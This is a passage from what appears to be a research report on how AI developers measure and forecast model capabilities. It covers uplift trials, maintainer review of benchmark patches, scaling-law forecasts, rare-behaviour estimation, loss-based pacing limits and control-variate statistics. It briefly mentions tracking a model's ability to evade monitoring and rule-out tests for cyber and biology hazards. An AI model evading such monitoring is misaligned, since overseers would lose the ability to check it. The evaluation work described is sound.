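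Asking people is much cheaper. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median self-reported speed-up was 3x, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. People may use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have thought worth doing. METR's employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate time savings of about 1.5x to 13x on the assisted tasks. The researcher who did this work considers those figures a soft upper limit on the true effect.

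Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret them. Kwa, a METR researcher, models this in a July 2026 note with the formula

U = [β g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1)).

U is a researcher's overall speed-up, g is the speed-up in coding, and β is the share of time coding took before AI. The parameter σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. If coding took half the time and becomes ten times faster, U is 1.8 when extra code cannot replace other work (σ = 0) and 5.5 when it can do so easily (σ = 2). Nobody knows the right value of σ for AI research, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

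Evidence from commercial software suggests a bottleneck between writing code and releasing it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%. App downloads did not rise correspondingly.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

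SWE-bench Verified runs automatic tests to grade a model's proposed change to a program, called a patch. In March 2026, METR published a comparison of these grades with the judgement of the software's maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They were not told whether a patch came from a person or an AI.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so that a model as good as the human programmers would score 100%.

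The models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the tasks on average. After the adjustment, the maintainers' score was 24 points lower, at about 32%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. PACE's average error in predicting SWE-bench Verified scores is about 2 points, much smaller than either gap, so predicting a benchmark accurately does not amount to predicting useful work.

Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. METR does not conclude that the models couldn't do better, because each had a single attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. METR also thinks better prompting could probably correct many of these faults.

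Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in these benchmarks often check for one particular solution and may reject other valid ones. METR checked failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid solution rejected in only one of them, so most of the errors in its sample came from tests that were too lenient.

### What has changed with newer models

By early 2026, METR thought that recent models did speed developers up materially. It has since tried a trial design in which nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Because everyone is given the same task, developers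 can't hold back the tasks where AI helps most. But this was a pilot with one easily measured task, and it compared one model with another, not with working without AI.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even this unusually direct study relied heavily on benchmarks, so it cannot fully check whether benchmark gains reflect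 faster research.

Newer models still do worse on complete projects than their benchmark scores might suggest, though they are improving quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat human work on 15.8% of freelance projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Better agent software accounts for some of the increase. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on the group's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that led its index of benchmark scores.

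### Why a constant correction factor is unsafe

Even if automatic tests overstate useful coding by 24 points, the recorded gaps vary too much to justify subtracting 24 points from every score.

| Cheaper or earlier measure | Result | More realistic or later measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of patches | 56% passed | Maintainers' judgement, adjusted | 32% |
| Developers' own estimates, early 2025 | 20% faster | Measured time | 19% slower |
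| Coding activity | Up to 180% more | Software releases | 30% more |
| People with 2025 chatbots | Almost none finished the harder attack chains | Agents with 2026 models | Solved every challenge |

Even within METR's study of patches, the average gap was 18 points for one project and 23 for another. The gap seemed to be shrinking over time for the first project and growing for the second, although both trends are uncertain. The models also failed for different reasons, with GPT-5 much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

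It isn't clear whether a correction should subtract a fixed number of points or multiply the score by a fixed factor. At the average score of 56%, subtracting 24 points and multiplying by 0.57 both give 32%. For a model that scores 95%, subtraction gives 71% and multiplication gives 54%. Data from models with middling scores cannot show which is right for a much stronger model.

A correction estimated on coding benchmarks also can't be applied to cyber benchmarks. Maintainers reject patches that are badly written or hard to maintain, but an attacker doesn't care about either as long as the attack works, so a cyber puzzle's automatic grade is closer to the attacker's own standard of success. Cyber puzzle scores overstate real-world ability mainly because the puzzles have no defenders and don't require the attacker to avoid detection.

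When a developer uses a proxy to rule out a capability, correcting the score downward can clear a model that has the capability. Suppose the developer would treat a true success rate of 50% as dangerous, and a model scores 80% on the proxy. Multiplying by 0.57 gives 46%, so the developer clears the model. But if users can close half the gap between 46% and 80% by giving the model feedback, the true rate is about 63%, and the developer has missed the capability.

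A developer who wants to rule out a capability should therefore not mark down a high score unless the same kind of model, with the best available elicitation, has done badly on the realistic test. If scores keep rising with the token budget, the model's true ability is probably even higher. Someone forecasting economic benefits is more concerned about overestimating ability and can reasonably mark a coding score down, but should measure the gap between the benchmark and the realistic test again for each new generation of models. This is practical for coding, since METR's check needed only four maintainers.

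## Predicting a large model's abilities from small training runs

All the checks so far need a finished model. A developer can also try to forecast a model's abilities before training it by extending a trend from much smaller models. This could give months of extra warning, and the small runs cost a tiny fraction of the large one. Such forecasts work well for the large model's accuracy at predicting text, but much less well for which tasks it will be able to do.

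### From computing power to task success

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its loss is its average error at this task. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results to get the loss, also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

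The usual forecast has two steps. A scaling law predicts the large model's loss from the computing power used to train it:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power, E is the loss that would remain however large C became, and A and α are constants that the developer fits to the small runs. An S-shaped curve then turns loss into success on a task:

success(L) = g + (h − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

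where g is the success rate from guessing, h is the highest achievable rate, m is the loss at which success is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the curve is.

A small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted success rate. Errors grow most at the curve's midpoint, where it is steepest, with a slope of magnitude k(h − g)/4. Suppose the success rate runs from g = 0 to h = 1, with its midpoint at a loss of m = 0.80 and a steepness of k = 100. If the scaling law predicts a loss of 0.80, give or take 0.01, the forecast success rate is 50%, with a range of 27% to 73%. If the predicted loss is 0.86, the same uncertainty gives a range of only 0.1% to 0.7%.

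The curve's position is also uncertain, which is usually the bigger problem. Suppose all the small models have losses above 0.86. Curves with midpoints of 0.80 and 0.75 both predict success rates below 1% for them, so the small runs can't show which curve is right. For a large model with a loss of 0.78, the first curve predicts 88% success and the second 5%.

Meta made a two-step forecast for its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024. It extrapolated from small runs over roughly four orders of magnitude of computing power and only slightly underestimated the model's score on a set of school science questions. However, Meta fitted the curve relating loss to success partly to its older Llama 2 models, which were already good at such questions. A developer forecasting a new dangerous capability would have no such older models to use.

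### Tasks with many steps

Small differences in reliability at each step become large differences over a whole task, as with AISI's 32-step range. The table gives the figures for a task of 20 independent, equally hard steps.

| Success at each step | Success on the whole task | Chance of no success in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004% | 99.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 92% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 31% |
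| 0.90 | 12% | almost 0 |
| 0.95 | 36% | almost 0 |

If a task requires 20 steps in a row to succeed, a small model that succeeds at 80% of steps completes about 1% of tasks, and a large model that succeeds at 95% completes about 36%. A developer who runs the small model 100 times will probably see at most two successes, and has nearly a one in three chance of seeing none. Zero successes in 100 trials shows only that the true completion rate is probably below 3%, so the per-step success rate could be anything up to 84%. The developer could not predict from this result that the large model will complete about a third of its attempts.

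Recording how far each attempt gets is much more informative than recording only whether it completes the task. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, 100 attempts that stop at the first failure include about 490 tries at individual steps. That is enough to estimate the per-step success rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, but most of those tries are at early steps. If testers put the model back on track after each failure, they get 2,000 tries spread evenly over the task, and the margin of error shrinks to under 2 points. With results from several small models, the developer can then extrapolate the trend in per-step success, which rises from 60% to 80% while whole-task success stays close to zero.

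Testers should report each step separately, because an average can hide a step that the model almost always fails. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 19 steps and 2% of the time at the last one, its average is 94%. Raising that average to the 20th power gives a 30% chance of completing the task, but the real chance is under 2%. The forecast then depends on when larger models will learn the hard step.

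Retries can also sharply raise whole-task success. If the model notices each failure and gets one more independent try, its per-step success rises from 0.80 to 0.96 and its success on the whole task from 1% to 44%. Better agent software or a larger token budget can produce this gain without any change in the model's loss.

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly in large models because of how researchers score them. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent jumps occurred with two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. Giving partial credit makes such jumps easier to forecast, but they remain just as dangerous, since an attacker who needs the whole task done gains little from a model that gets halfway.

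### How well the forecasts have done

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, contains the best-known success. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on its own code accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast the results on a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the computing power and the formula

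−average of ln(pass rate) = B × C^(−β).

The logarithm serves the same purpose as per-step scores, because it makes the difference between pass rates of 0.1% and 1% visible. OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. They were very accurate for the group of problems OpenAI plotted and nearly as accurate for most of the other groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only if small models solve a problem at least occasionally, so it can't predict the abilities that small models lack completely, which matter most for a rule-out.

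OpenAI also described a test on which accuracy fell as models grew, until GPT-4 got nearly every question right. Models had to judge whether a bet was wise without being swayed by how it turned out.

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues examined why multiple-choice scores are so hard to forecast, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. The probability that a model assigns to the correct answer rises fairly smoothly with scale. But whether the model picks that answer also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers, which change much less regularly with scale. For example, a small model might give the correct option 30% and none of the others more than 25%, and so get the question right. A larger model might give the correct option 40% but a wrong one 45%, and get it wrong. Each step from the raw probabilities to a right-or-wrong score weakens the relationship with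 scale.

In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 39% of them. On the rest, scores were noisy, stayed flat, got worse or jumped. Seemingly minor choices also mattered. For example, changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. Some of these failures probably occurred because the models were too small to do the tasks, but a developer making predictions from small training runs has only small models to work from.

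Rankings are easier to forecast than scores. For the 2025 project DataDecide, Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes of up to a billion parameters. To predict which of two collections would produce the better billion-parameter model, they compared two 150-million-parameter models, one trained on each collection, and were right about 80% of the time. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried did better with the same computing power. When they scored the small models by the probability they gave the correct answer, rather than by whether they answered correctly, predictions for some benchmarks were right more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the large model's computing power. Such comparisons could help a developer choose which hazardous documents to remove from its training data, but they would not show whether the large model ends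 up below a danger threshold. The largest models in the study were also far smaller than frontier models.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto avoided training runs altogether. In 2024, they used about 100 public models to build what they call observational scaling laws, which put general ability, estimated from standard benchmarks, in the place of loss:

ability = θ × ln(C) + ν

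ln(success / (1 − success)) = a + b × ability

Each family of models has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more ability from the same computing power, but a and b are the same for all families. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and predicted the results of stronger ones reasonably well, including GPT-4's results as an agent. Because the method predicts one benchmark from others, it has the same weakness as the back-tests of finished models, which is that its predictions rely mostly on general ability.

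Most forecasts from small runs cover only pretraining, but much of a modern model's skill comes from the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward the model for solving problems. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues showed that this stage can be predictable too. They fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training and correctly predicted the progress of a run that used 100,000 GPU-hours. They predicted performance on problems similar to the training problems, so the result doesn't show that the model's other abilities can be predicted.

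### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers test a finished model on perhaps a few thousand queries, but users will send it billions. If a model behaves badly in none of 1,000 tests, its true rate of bad behavior could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents per million queries.

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to get more from the same tests. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model will respond in the harmful way, instead of recording whether it happened to do so once. They do this by sampling many answers or, for a specific harmful text, by calculating its probability directly. Each query then gets a score:

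ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a threshold ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The tester fits this line to the highest-scoring queries and extends it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth worst has a one in a million chance of producing the behaviour and the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in queries raises the highest score by about 0.41. With a million queries, it would be about −1.00, which corresponds to a probability of 6.5%. A behaviour that the testers would almost certainly never have seen would then have a real chance of appearing in response to a single query. (A real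 forecast would use more than two points.)

Jones and colleagues found that forecasts of behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions held up for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. Attackers search for queries that produce the dangerous behaviour, so the forecast is best read as an estimate of the risk from ordinary use and a lower limit on the risk from misuse.

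### A trend that changed direction

A scaling law applies only to the training methods it was fitted to, and developers keep changing their methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of model designs and text datasets from 2019 through 2025. At the largest scale they tested, the improvement in data was equivalent to using 12 times as much computing power, and the improvement in design to using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, a scaling law fitted to 2019 methods would need to assume about 44 times the actual computing power to predict a 2025 model's performance correctly.

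Loss trends can change suddenly. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, or seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the factor is between four and ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

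A scaling law with steadily growing computing power would have predicted the opposite. If C grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by the same proportion every year, so annual improvements get smaller. If a model had a loss of 0.90 in February 2026, the old trend would give a loss of about 0.88 nine months later, and the new one about 0.78. On the curve from the start of this section, with its midpoint at 0.80, those losses correspond to success rates of 0.02% and 85%.

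The acceleration may be a one-off catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that a model from around March 2026 reportedly combined two years of research. If so, extending the steep part of the line would be as misleading as extending the flat part was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape is an artefact of the measurement, but calls this unlikely, though OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small. People inside OpenAI could probably have predicted the change from small runs with the new methods, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the published trend alone.

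The relationship between loss and ability also changed, which is worse for a two-step forecast. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, OpenAI's loss barely changed, although its models became far more capable through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In 2026 the loss fell quickly, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration. A curve fitted to one of these periods would therefore have failed in the other. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores could improve without a fall in loss.

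### Loss as a yardstick for the whole industry

Despite these problems, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that the many techniques for making models useful mostly draw on intelligence that models gain by learning to predict text. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

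Loss is worth taking seriously because it is a single continuous number that does not hit a ceiling as most benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before anyone has taught the model to use tools or follow instructions. It also seems to have fallen as models became more capable. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but it offers no curve that connects these values to particular abilities, and three examples chosen afterwards would not be enough to fit one.

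Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His main reason is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures he used, with capability measured on an index of Anthropic's:

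| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let the more capable o3 through. Kaplan picked these models to make a point, and over a wider range of models, lower loss goes with greater ability. But a few such exceptions are enough to make a rule-out miss a capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3, much of which came from reinforcement learning.

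Kaplan also objects that developers could manipulate the number and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and in some cases it may be unclear whether a change in training counts as cheating. They would still support a limit on loss as part of a wider set of restrictions, if a reasonable third party administered the limit.

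Developers also can't compare their loss measurements yet, because each measures loss on its own code and models divide text into tokens differently. Both problems seem fixable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared set of test texts. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, corrected for the token differences and got much the same results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

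Ivanov's analysis also gives the best estimate of how much models improve in ways their loss doesn't reflect. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released over 18 months, and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its loss before reinforcement learning. The fit was good (R² = 0.90). Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the 13.3 points a year that the best models of this kind gained overall. A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain.

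Besides loss, Kaplan proposes tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All of these need a finished or partly trained model, so they give less warning. A developer that wants the early warning from small runs can still forecast from loss if it adds an allowance for what happens after pretraining and updates that allowance regularly. If a given loss was low-risk in 2025, a model with the same loss in 2027 would be about 14 points more capable at Ivanov's rate.

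## Combining many cheap measurements with a few expensive ones

The proxies discussed so far replace the expensive test. In multi-fidelity modelling, engineers instead keep the slow simulation and use results from faster models only to make its estimate more precise. Replacing the slow simulation outright saves more time but usually leaves an error of unknown size, as Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger explain in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018).

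An AI developer can use the same approach when a test has many separate cases. Suppose a model answers 2,000 difficult biology questions. A program grades all the answers, and experts grade 100 of them chosen at random.

### The control-variate estimator

Let Y be the experts' grade for an answer and X the program's grade. Experts grade n answers, and the program grades N answers, including those n. The estimate of the average expert grade over all N answers is

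estimate = Ȳ_n + β (X̄_N − X̄_n),

where a bar means an average and β is a weight. Statisticians call X a control variate.

Suppose the 100 answers graded by experts average 50 points out of 100. The program's scores average 66 on those same answers but 62 on all 2,000. The experts' sample was probably a little better than the model's usual work, so with β = 0.8 the estimate falls to 50 + 0.8 × (62 − 66) = 46.8.

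The program grades 16 points higher than the experts, but this raises both of its averages equally and so cancels out. If the experts' sample is random, the difference between the program's two averages is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β, even if the program grades very badly.

A bad grader does make the estimate less precise. Let σ² be the variance of Y, τ² the variance of X, and ρ the correlation between them. Three quantities determine the variance of the estimate:

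- The experts' average has a variance of σ²/n.
- The difference between the program's two averages has a variance of τ²(1/n − 1/N).
- The covariance between the experts' average and that difference is −ρστ(1/n − 1/N). It is negative when ρ is positive, because a sample of unusually good answers raises Ȳ_n and X̄_n together.

Combining them gives

variance = σ²/n + (β²τ² − 2βρστ)(1/n − 1/N).

This is smallest when β = ρσ/τ, and it then equals

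variance = (σ²/n)[1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)].

When N is much larger than n, the fraction of the variance that remains is 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, which is equivalent to having about five times as many expert grades, while a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%, equivalent to having only a third more. In the example, if both sets of grades have a standard deviation of 30 points and correlate at 0.8, the standard error falls from 3.0 to 1.9 points. The developer would need about 255 expert grades to get the same precision without the program.

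The relevant correlation here is between grades across different answers by one model. PACE's average correlation of 0.81 was across the scores of different models, so it doesn't measure how well a program can pick out one model's better answers.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Cheap measurements still cost something, so a developer has to decide how many to buy. Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation*, worked out the best split. If an expensive measurement costs C and a cheap one costs c, the budget is nC + Nc. The variance above can also be written as

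σ²[(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N],

and for a fixed budget it is smallest when

N/n = [ρ / √(1 − ρ²)] × √(C/c).

Compared with spending the whole budget on expensive measurements, the variance then changes by a factor of

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c/C))².

If a cheap grade costs 1% as much as an expert's, the factor is 0.28 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.84 for a correlation of 0.5. Variance is inversely proportional to the budget, so the original precision would take 28% or 84% of the original budget. At a correlation of 0.9, the developer should buy about 21 cheap grades for every expert grade, spending 17% of the money on the cheap ones. At 0.5, it should buy about six for every expert grade.

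| Cost of a cheap grade, relative to an expert's | Factor at ρ = 0.5 | Factor at ρ = 0.7 | Factor at ρ = 0.9 | Lowest correlation that helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

A factor above 1 means the developer should have spent everything on experts. The table also shows that once a grader is cheap, improving its accuracy helps much more than cutting its cost further. At a correlation of 0.7, even a free grader would leave 51% of the variance.

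Engineers can save far more than this because their approximate simulations are much better proxies than any automatic grader of free-text answers. In one example from Peherstorfer and colleagues, a fitted approximation predicted how far a damaged plate would bend. Its predictions correlated at 0.998 with the full simulation and took less than four millionths as much computation, so the formula gives a saving of about 190 times.

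Adding a second cheap source helps only if it provides information that the first one lacks. Peherstorfer and colleagues found that a varied set of cheap sources is often better than a set of accurate but similar ones. Two automatic graders built on the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add little information.

### Prediction-powered inference

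AI evaluation researchers call this approach prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023. It combines a small set of human labels with a model's predictions for a much larger set of unlabelled cases. The original version in effect fixes β at 1. If the human and automatic grades have equal variance, this makes the estimate worse whenever their correlation is below 0.5. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best weight from the data.

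*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers since 2024 that apply these ideas to AI evaluation, typically with a language model as the cheap judge and people as the expensive one. The savings depend on how good the judge is. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, and GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choice 68% of the time. If each side wins half the comparisons and there are no ties, 68% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.37. Unlimited judgements of this quality would improve precision as much as collecting about 16% more human labels.

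The paper addresses this by training a classifier to predict which comparisons the judge and people will agree on, and keeping the judge's labels only for those. This seems sensible, since a judge may be reliable on factual errors but poor on matters of taste. A cheap source can therefore be useful even when its overall correlation is low.

In 2024, Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters for frontier models because a developer testing its strongest model usually has no stronger judge, though a program that checks answers against an expert's marking guide may have an advantage over a language model alone.

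The method could also make an uplift trial more precise. Many novices would write a plan for a laboratory task, which is the cheap measurement, and a random subset would then attempt the task, which is the expensive one. In the Active Site trial, 29 of the 77 people with AI models made workable choices for assembling DNA, and all 12 successes came from those 29. The correlation between having a workable plan and succeeding was therefore 0.55. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of extra plans would improve precision by at most as much as adding about 44% more laboratory participants. If a plan cost 3% as much as a laboratory participant, the best split of a fixed budget would cut the variance by only 14%. That reduction is useful, but a trial with nine successes would still be imprecise.

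### Kennedy and O'Hagan's model

A control variate improves an estimate of one average. Often a developer wants to predict the expensive result for a case that has only a cheap result, such as a new AI model. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, proposed the method from which most later ones descend, and demonstrated it on two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. In simplified notation, the model is

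expensive(x) = a × cheap(x) + d(x),

where x describes the case, a is a scaling factor and d is the discrepancy, meaning whatever the scaled cheap result gets wrong.

Fernández-Godino, Park and colleagues, in *Issues in Deciding Whether to Use Multifidelity Surrogates*, give an example in which this works perfectly. The expensive function is sin(20x) + x, which oscillates too quickly to reconstruct from three points. The cheap function is 0.8 sin(20x) + 0.5x + 0.5. Multiplying it by 1.25 reproduces the oscillation exactly and leaves a discrepancy of 0.375x − 0.625, a straight line that three expensive results are more than enough to fit. A curve fitted to those three results alone had a typical error of 0.96, while the combined model had none.

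The cheap source doesn't need to be accurate, but its errors have to follow a simple pattern. *Uncertainty-aware multi-fidelity surrogate modeling with noisy data* (2024) states the general condition that combining cheap and expensive data beats using expensive data alone only if the difference between them is simpler to model than the expensive function itself.

Kennedy and O'Hagan treat both the cheap function and the discrepancy as Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a flexible curve with a margin of error at every point. It assumes that nearby points have similar values. Suppose the discrepancy has variance v, and we have one expensive result near a new case. If the discrepancies at the two points have correlation r, the remaining variance at the new case is v(1 − r²). With r = 0.9, the nearby result removes 81% of the variance.

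As the new case moves away from all the expensive data, r falls to zero. The prediction then becomes the scaled cheap result plus the average discrepancy, and the margin of error stops growing once the variance reaches v. But the analyst estimated a, v and the average discrepancy from the old cases, so the margin is right only if the new case follows the same pattern.

Suppose x is a model's general ability, the cheap result is a benchmark score and the expensive result is uplift in percentage points. Among older models, a is 0.2 and the discrepancy averages −3 with a standard deviation of 2. A much more capable model scores 80, so its predicted uplift is 0.2 × 80 − 3 = 13 points, give or take about 4. If newer models no longer give the wrong advice that held novices back, the true uplift might be 25 points. Running the benchmark on a hundred more models would not reveal this, because it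 would reduce uncertainty only about benchmark scores.

### Cases where cheap data made predictions worse

Fitting methods often fail to ignore bad cheap data, though in principle they can do so by setting a to zero. In *Some Considerations Regarding the Use of Multi-fidelity Kriging*, Toal describes an attempt to predict the weighted average of an aircraft wing section's drag at three speeds, using the drag at just one of those speeds as the cheap measurement.

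| Data used | Accuracy of predictions (r²) |
|---|---|
| 150 expensive results | 0.937 |
| 100 expensive, 250 cheap at Mach 0.75 | 0.957 |
| 100 expensive, 250 cheap at Mach 0.2 | 0.221 |

Drag at Mach 0.75 had an r² of 0.95 with the weighted average, while drag at Mach 0.2 had almost no correlation with it. Drag at Mach 0.2 was included in the average, but it had little weight and involved a different kind of airflow.

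Adding cheap data can make predictions of the expensive measurement less accurate. This happened on some of Toal's mathematical test functions, even though the extra points improved the model of the cheap function. Toal recommends combining the two only if their r² is above 0.9 (a correlation of about 0.95), there are more cheap points than expensive ones, and cheap runs take between 10% and 80% of the budget. This requires a much higher correlation than a control variate does, because the model has to be accurate at every point, not just on average.

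Fernández-Godino and colleagues report a turbine problem in which researchers used 100 sets of data to compare models fitted to both cheap and expensive results with models fitted to the expensive results alone. The combined model was more accurate in 59 sets with the better of two cheap simulations, but in only 18 with the poorer one. In the other 123 comparisons, adding the cheap data made the model less accurate. The usual fitting method discarded the cheap data in three of those 123. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some expensive results and tests how well the model predicts them, identified the harm in 67, just over half.

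A cheap source can still be useful when its overall correlation with the expensive one is low. In *Characterising Harmful Data Sources When Constructing Multi-fidelity Surrogate Models*, Andrés-Thió, Muñoz and Smith-Miles (2024) describe earlier work showing that a cheap source can be valuable if it is often accurate locally, even when its overall accuracy is fairly low. They also point out that most guidelines on when to trust a cheap source come from studies with far more data than a practitioner would have.

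### Too few pairs

Control variates have a similar problem when testers must estimate ρ and β from a few cases. If the true correlation is zero, the correlation observed in five pairs of grades still has a 39% chance of being stronger than 0.5, positive or negative. With 30 pairs, the chance is about 0.5%.

An imprecise β also adds noise. For normally distributed grades and a very large N, estimating β from the same n cases multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). The cheap data then help only if ρ² is greater than 1/(n − 2), so the true correlation must be above 0.58 with five cases, 0.35 with ten and 0.19 with 30.

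Peherstorfer and colleagues recommend estimating the correlation from a small pilot sample, and say that small errors in the estimate make little difference. That is reasonable for simulations that correlate at 0.99. But with 20 pairs and an observed correlation of 0.7, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.37 to 0.87, so adding the cheap data might be equivalent to having anywhere from 16% more expert grades to four times as many. A developer should treat the precision it calculates from such a pilot as provisional.

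### Expensive cases that are not a random sample

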